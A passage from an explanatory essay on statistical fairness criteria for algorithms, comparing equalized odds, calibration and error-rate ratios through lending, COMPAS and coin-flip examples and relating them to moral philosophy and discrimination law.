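| Share of accepted applicants who repay | 0.70 | 0.70 |
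| True positive rate | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| False positive rate | 0.67 | 0.11 |

The score is calibrated in both groups, and everyone faces the same cutoff. The only sign of a problem is in the error rates, because the bank turns away 70% of the people in Group 1 who would repay. Corbett-Davies and Goel would also fault this bank, since they require estimates to use all the available information. An auditor who sees only scores and outcomes cannot check whether the bank's estimates do, but a large gap in error rates is a reason to investigate.

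The same question arises about the four sets of applicants in the earlier table. The accepted applicants in Group 1 may have had only a 61% chance of repaying because their circumstances were less certain, or because the lender had less information about them. If one more credit report per person would have separated the repayers from the defaulters, the repayers in Group 1 were worse off because the lender chose not to buy it.

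Hardt and colleagues argued that their criteria give lenders an incentive to collect better data. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that false positive rates are a poor guide to the quality of information. In their model of violent reoffending in Broward County, the AUC was slightly higher for Black defendants than for white defendants (0.76 against 0.75), even though the false positive rate for Black defendants was much higher. They then made the predictions for Black defendants worse by merging high-risk and low-risk people and giving them all the average score. The false positive rates became equal when the AUC for Black defendants fell to 0.57, barely better than chance.

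This is a good argument against equalizing false positive rates alone, but a weaker one against equalized odds, which also compares the shares of reoffenders the tool identified. A tool that predicts so poorly for Black defendants would almost certainly identify a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones at the same false positive rate, and so would fail equalized odds.

### Who bears the cost of mistakes?

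Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that equalizing error rates can hurt both groups. They suppose that society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which means detaining anyone with at least a 25% risk. In the Broward County data, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. The least costly way to equalize false positive rates is to raise the cutoff to 31% for Black defendants and lower it to 17% for white ones. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but its conclusions make sense only in this order.)

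Courts would then detain white defendants at levels of risk that society had decided to accept. They would also release Black defendants whose risk was above the 25% cutoff. Most victims of violent crime know the offender, so the additional victims would mostly come from those defendants' communities. Corbett-Davies and Goel make a similar argument about lending, where borrowers who default also bear costs.

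But the harms and benefits do not fall on the same people within a community. The higher cutoff frees a Black defendant with a 28% risk and leaves his neighbours exposed to that risk. The common cutoff detains someone who would not have reoffended in order to keep others safe. Adding up the effects for each community doesn't settle whether innocent people in one group should face a greater chance of detention than innocent people in another, which is the question that concerns supporters of equal error rates.

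A common cutoff is also best only if mistakes are equally harmful for everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that detaining a Black defendant may do more social harm than detaining a white one, that a lender may not have enough money for every good applicant, and that one person's loan can affect other people. They accept that these facts may justify different cutoffs for different groups, but they would choose the cutoffs by estimating the consequences, and equal error rates would be at most a by-product.

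Screening one patient for diabetes doesn't take a test away from anyone else, and patients and doctors broadly agree on what a good decision is. But a lender and its applicants have partly opposed interests. Refusing someone with a 45% chance of repaying may be right for the lender and wrong for the applicant, so showing that a cutoff minimizes the lender's losses isn't enough to show that it is fair to both.

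### A fair forecast that fails almost every test

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, lists eleven statistical criteria, including equal false positive and false negative rates, and argues that none is necessary for fairness except perhaps calibration within groups. His argument rests on an example in which people flip coins whose chances of landing heads are known.

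Suppose there are 20 people in each of two rooms. In Room A, 15 people have coins with a 60% chance of heads and 5 have coins with a 20% chance. In Room B, 10 people have coins with a 70% chance and 10 have coins with a 30% chance. A forecaster reads the chance marked on each coin, ignores the room, and predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50%. On average, the results are:

| Measure | Room A | Room B |
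|---|---|---|
| People who flip heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 6/10 = 0.60 | 3/10 = 0.30 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 = 0.10 | 3/10 = 0.30 |
| Correct when predicting heads | 9/15 = 0.60 | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| Correct when predicting tails | 4/5 = 0.80 | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| Predicted heads | 15/20 = 0.75 | 10/20 = 0.50 |

No forecaster could do better, and this one does not seem to treat anyone unfairly because of their room. The rooms have the same base rate, but every other rate differs between them. The conflict between criteria that arises when base rates differ, as in the COMPAS dispute, therefore cannot fully explain such gaps.

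The example is a convincing argument against the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates, but it concerns only predictions. Hedden allows that people can use a fair prediction unfairly. He also accepts that unequal error rates may be some evidence of unfairness, which is close to what Hardt and colleagues claimed.

It is less clear how much the coin example tells us about lending. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarizes a reply she wrote with Viganò, Heitz and Loi. The forecast for each coin depends only on that coin, whereas a lender usually predicts what one person will do from what similar people did. She and her co-authors argue that this difference matters morally. Fairness may therefore impose a condition on predictions about people that it doesn't impose on forecasts about coins.

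A lender can also nearly always learn more about an applicant, whereas we can learn nothing more about a coin once we know its chance of heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a criterion by Lazar and Stone that takes this into account. They consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and developers could improve it without an unreasonable loss of accuracy for others. Under this criterion the coin forecaster is fair, because no improvement is possible. The lender's model, with an accuracy of 0.80 for Group 0 and 0.70 for Group 1, would be unfair if Group 1 is disadvantaged and better data are available at a reasonable cost.

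Hedden's exception for calibration is disputed too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a score must have the same evidential meaning whichever group a person belongs to. Hu objects that a score can be calibrated for Black and white people, and for men and women, but only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every group to which people belong. For example, the 70% score from the bank that used only postcodes was accurate for both groups in North, but not for North's residents with good credit histories.

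### Comparing the balance of errors

Deborah Hellman defends a different comparison of errors. As Hedden describes her view, the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate should be the same for every group, because a difference may show that the decision maker weighs the two kinds of mistake differently for different groups. Hellman treats unequal ratios as possible evidence of unfairness but doesn't claim that fairness always requires equal ones. Babic and Johnson King use the same ratio to judge whether a decision maker cares equally about each group.

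In ProPublica's data, the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate is 1.6 for Black defendants (0.45 divided by 0.28) and 0.49 for white defendants (0.23 divided by 0.48). COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk at a higher rate than it missed Black defendants who did, and the reverse was true for white defendants. In Hellman's view, this difference between the groups needs an explanation.

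But the ratio, like other error rates, depends on how risk is distributed. The coin forecaster's ratio is 6 in Room A and 1 in Room B, although it used the same cutoff in both rooms. A difference in ratios therefore can't prove that someone cared less about one group.

Error rates can also be higher for one group even when the ratios are equal. The original lender has a ratio of 1 in both groups (0.20 divided by 0.20 and 0.30 divided by 0.30), so it passes Hellman's test but fails both equations of equalized odds. The ratio measures whether a decision maker leans towards one kind of mistake, not how often each group suffers mistakes, so an auditor who cares about both needs both comparisons.

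### Equality of opportunity in political philosophy

There is also an argument in favour of equal error rates. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) connects them to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that people with equal talent and equal willingness to use it should have the same prospects whatever their social background. Economists formalize this by requiring that, among people with the same "effort", the distribution of a policy's benefits not depend on circumstances such as race or sex. "Effort" here covers everything for which we may hold people responsible.

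Heidari and colleagues apply this to predictions by defining a person's advantage as what the person receives minus what the person deserves on the basis of effort. Suppose that repayers deserve a loan and defaulters do not. Desert is then Y, the result is Ŷ, and the advantage is Ŷ − Y:

| Applicant | Decision | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | Accepted | 0 |
| Would repay | Refused | −1 |
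| Would default | Accepted | +1 |
| Would default | Refused | 0 |

Rawls's condition requires that equally deserving people have the same chance of each advantage, whatever their group. In lending, this means that the chance of refusal for people who deserve a loan is the same in every group, and so is the chance of approval for people who don't. These two requirements are the two equations of equalized odds.

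Other assumptions about what people deserve lead to other criteria. If everyone is equally deserving, the same condition gives demographic parity. A "luck egalitarian" version of the condition compares people with others in their own group. It gives equal precision and equal negative predictive value if we assume that the prediction measures what people deserve and the true label measures what they get. Heidari and colleagues therefore interpret the conflict between criteria as a conflict between moral assumptions, and don't endorse any one criterion.

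Treating a gap as unfair relies on the weak assumption that everyone with the same true label is equally deserving. Suppose two people borrow the same amount and manage their money equally carefully, but one loses her job in a recession and defaults. Equalized odds puts them in different classes, although they differ only in luck. Heidari and colleagues mention that drunk driving laws are based on risk instead, and punish everyone who drives drunk, whether or not they cause an accident.

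Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose a more general principle that does not depend on the true label. They call a decision rule unfair if people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes have different statistical prospects of benefit or harm. Equalized odds is a special case in which only the true label justifies unequal outcomes. That assumption is plausible for a medical test, where someone either has the disease or doesn't. It is less plausible for repayment, and still less for a label such as "past managers promoted this person".

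### When the true label carries past injustice

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell object to relying on such labels. They call a fairness measure "bias preserving" if a classifier that reproduces its labels perfectly always satisfies it. Equalized odds and equal opportunity both qualify, and so do 11 of the other 18 measures in a 2018 review. Hardt and colleagues had presented the same property as an advantage over demographic parity.

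Suppose 600 of 1,000 men and 600 of 1,000 women would do well in a senior job, but past managers promoted all 600 of those men and only 400 of those women. A classifier that learns to copy these promotions exactly has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 for both sexes, so it satisfies equalized odds even though it turns down a third of the women who would do well. Here the label, past promotion, is a bad measure of ability, and better records would reveal the problem.

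Better records don't help if the label is accurate but reflects an earlier injustice. One group may really repay loans less often because discrimination has kept its wages low. Wachter and colleagues argue that equalized odds treats this difference as a neutral starting point. Their example is the algorithm that assigned school-leaving grades in England in 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams. It fitted grades to each school's past results, so strong students at schools with weak results got lower grades than they deserved. The government soon replaced those grades with teachers' predictions, but this didn't change the unequal schooling behind the past results.

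Equalized odds reflects the bias in the labels exactly only if the classifier is perfect, so Wachter and colleagues go too far when they say "exactly" without that condition. Under equalized odds, an imperfect classifier passes on only part of the historical difference. For example, the adjusted lender turned a 20-point gap in base rates into an 8-point gap in acceptance.

They instead propose measures, such as demographic parity, that force people to decide openly which differences a system may reproduce. They admit that these measures can also do harm, for instance if more people go bankrupt because their wages are too low to repay their loans.

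Hardt and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They noted that equalized odds needs reliable outcomes, but that all supervised learning (training a model on labelled examples) does too. A label too biased for a fairness test is therefore also too biased for training the model. They advised developers to examine how a label is defined and measured before using it. Their argument is a fair reply to anyone who would drop the test and keep the model. But it doesn't make the test any better at finding the problem, because a model and a test that use the same biased label will share its errors.

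### What discrimination law asks

Discrimination law generally starts from gaps in outcomes rather than gaps in error rates. In Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), a company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black workers. The United States Supreme Court found the requirement illegal because it had little to do with performance on the job. As Corbett-Davies and Goel explain, this doctrine of disparate impact applies regardless of the employer's motives but prohibits only unjustified differences. A court that finds a gap in outcomes must therefore still decide whether it is justified.

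Wachter and colleagues describe a similar sequence in European Union law. A claimant shows that a practice puts a protected group at a significant disadvantage, and the defendant may then show that the practice serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate. Some of the courts' tests for disadvantage resemble demographic parity. A company that cites its equal error rates is in effect arguing that the true label justifies the difference in acceptance rates. Wachter and colleagues think it should have to defend that claim, especially where earlier discrimination helped to produce the labels. They believe the law aims at "substantive" equality, which includes removing the effects of past disadvantage, but acknowledge that legal scholars disagree about what this requires of companies.

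A legislature could require by law that error rates be equal across groups. A bill proposed in Idaho in 2019 would have done so for tools that assess defendants before trial, but legislators did not adopt the requirement. Under it, a gap in error rates would have been a violation rather than a reason to investigate, even where a court had applied a single cutoff to accurate estimates of risk.

Wachter and colleagues think the choice of measure matters less for diagnosing a system than for deciding how it should treat people. In the promotion example, an investigator can report both that the error rates are equal and that the classifier promotes 60% of men and 40% of women. The next step is to find out why managers promoted so few women, which requires personnel files and interviews as well as the confusion tables.
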